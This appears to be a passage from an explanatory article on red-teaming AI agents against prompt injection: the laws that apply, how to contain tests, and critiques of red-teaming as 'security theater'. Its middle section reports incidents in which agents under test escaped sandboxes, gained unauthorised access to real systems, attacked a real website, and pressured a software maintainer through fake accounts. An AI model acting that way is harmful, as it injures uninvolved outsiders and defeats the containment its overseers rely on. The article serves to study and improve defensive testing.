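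Probably none of this would require anyone to test the inbox assistant. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Stealing one person's tax documents isn't a systemic risk in this sense. Article 55 also applies only to the model's provider, so a company that merely builds an assistant on someone else's model has no duty under it.

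Europe's older General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to requiring red-teaming. Article 32 requires organisations that handle personal data to protect it with measures suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing those measures. The article doesn't mention red-teaming, but a company that let an agent read people's mail without testing it against a hostile email would struggle to argue that it had complied.

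California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't require a red-team exercise. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to impose similar duties from January 2027.

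Anthropic uses one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to explain how it meets both California's law and the EU code. None of these laws sets a maximum success rate for attacks.

### When testing harms outsiders

More testing brings its own risk, because an agent under test can affect real systems. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

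The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. It had given agents internet access in a cybersecurity test so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In a few runs, the agents used that access against real people outside the task. According to AISI's later investigation, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but no harm resulted.

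AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made before resuming most of its work around the start of October: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments.

IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (November 2026), a Chinese news report, described a test in which the research company Trajectory Labs gave about 40 Gemini agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the real website of Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. When the testers moved them to a local copy of the site, some got back to the real one.

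These were mostly tests of what agents would do when pursuing a difficult goal. An injection test starts from a milder goal, such as summarising the mail, but it can still go wrong. If the simulated mailbox can reach the internet, a hijacked assistant might send a real person's data to a real address. An attacker program with a terminal also needs to be contained, because its training rewards it for finding ways around obstacles.

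Australia's government published *Securing AI testing environments* on November 12. The guidance is for organisations that test the cyber abilities of models and agents or plan to use them in cyber defence. It focuses on tests where an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where the testers have reduced the model's safeguards. Under the guidance, organisations should work out before such a test how the agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. They should give it few permissions and short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. After the test, they should fix any weaknesses and use what they learned to design the next one.

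The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The Trajectory Labs test supports this, because the agents attacked Epoch AI's website while the developer interface's safeguards were on. For the inbox test, the simplest precautions are a network that blocks everything by default and a mail tool that can deliver only to simulated addresses.

Containment makes the test conditions less like those after release. If an agent can't reach the internet, developers can't observe how it would behave there, and an agent that notices the restrictions may realise it is being tested. Developers can make up some of the difference by simulating more of the outside world, as DTap does with more than 50 services. That seems better than exposing strangers to the risks of a test they never agreed to.

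### The charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared industry exercises with the research literature. They found little agreement on the purpose of red-teaming, what testers should attack, what resources they should have or which decisions the results should inform. They argued that red-teaming could be useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that appear to provide protection but don't.

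The charge applied to much of what developers published at the time, and to some of what they published later. The original GPT-5 system card, for instance, described more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers. Those numbers measure effort, so readers can't tell from them how often an attack worked or what OpenAI would have done if more had worked.

Since 2024, testers have dealt with part of the criticism. The best published results now come with a description of the attacker, the number of attempts and the safeguards that were active, so readers can tell what the reported figure means. Results also affect what developers do. One example is the limited trial of the Chrome agent. Another is Anthropic's decision to temporarily set Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards to leave a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms.

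But developers still choose most of the tests, run them and decide which results to publish. They also decide what counts as good enough, usually without committing to a standard beforehand. Little of this has changed since Feffer and colleagues wrote.

Outside testers could provide a stronger check if they had better access. Anthropic gives some of them versions of a model with and without harmlessness training, and it considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. Its announcement of Opus 5.5 names Frontier Design and METR as outside evaluators. METR (2026) describes a narrow study of whether the model would speed up AI research at Anthropic, not a general assessment of its safety. METR did not assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It had ten business days of access through the developer interface and received no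 payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR ran five capability tasks in ten days, which may be enough time for that kind of test but is short for an adaptive attacker that has to learn how a new agent fails. A tester who sees only the developer interface also can't check the filters in the finished product. A useful test for prompt injection would give outsiders the complete agent in a contained environment, enough time to adapt their attacks, and the right to publish the success rate without the developer's edits.
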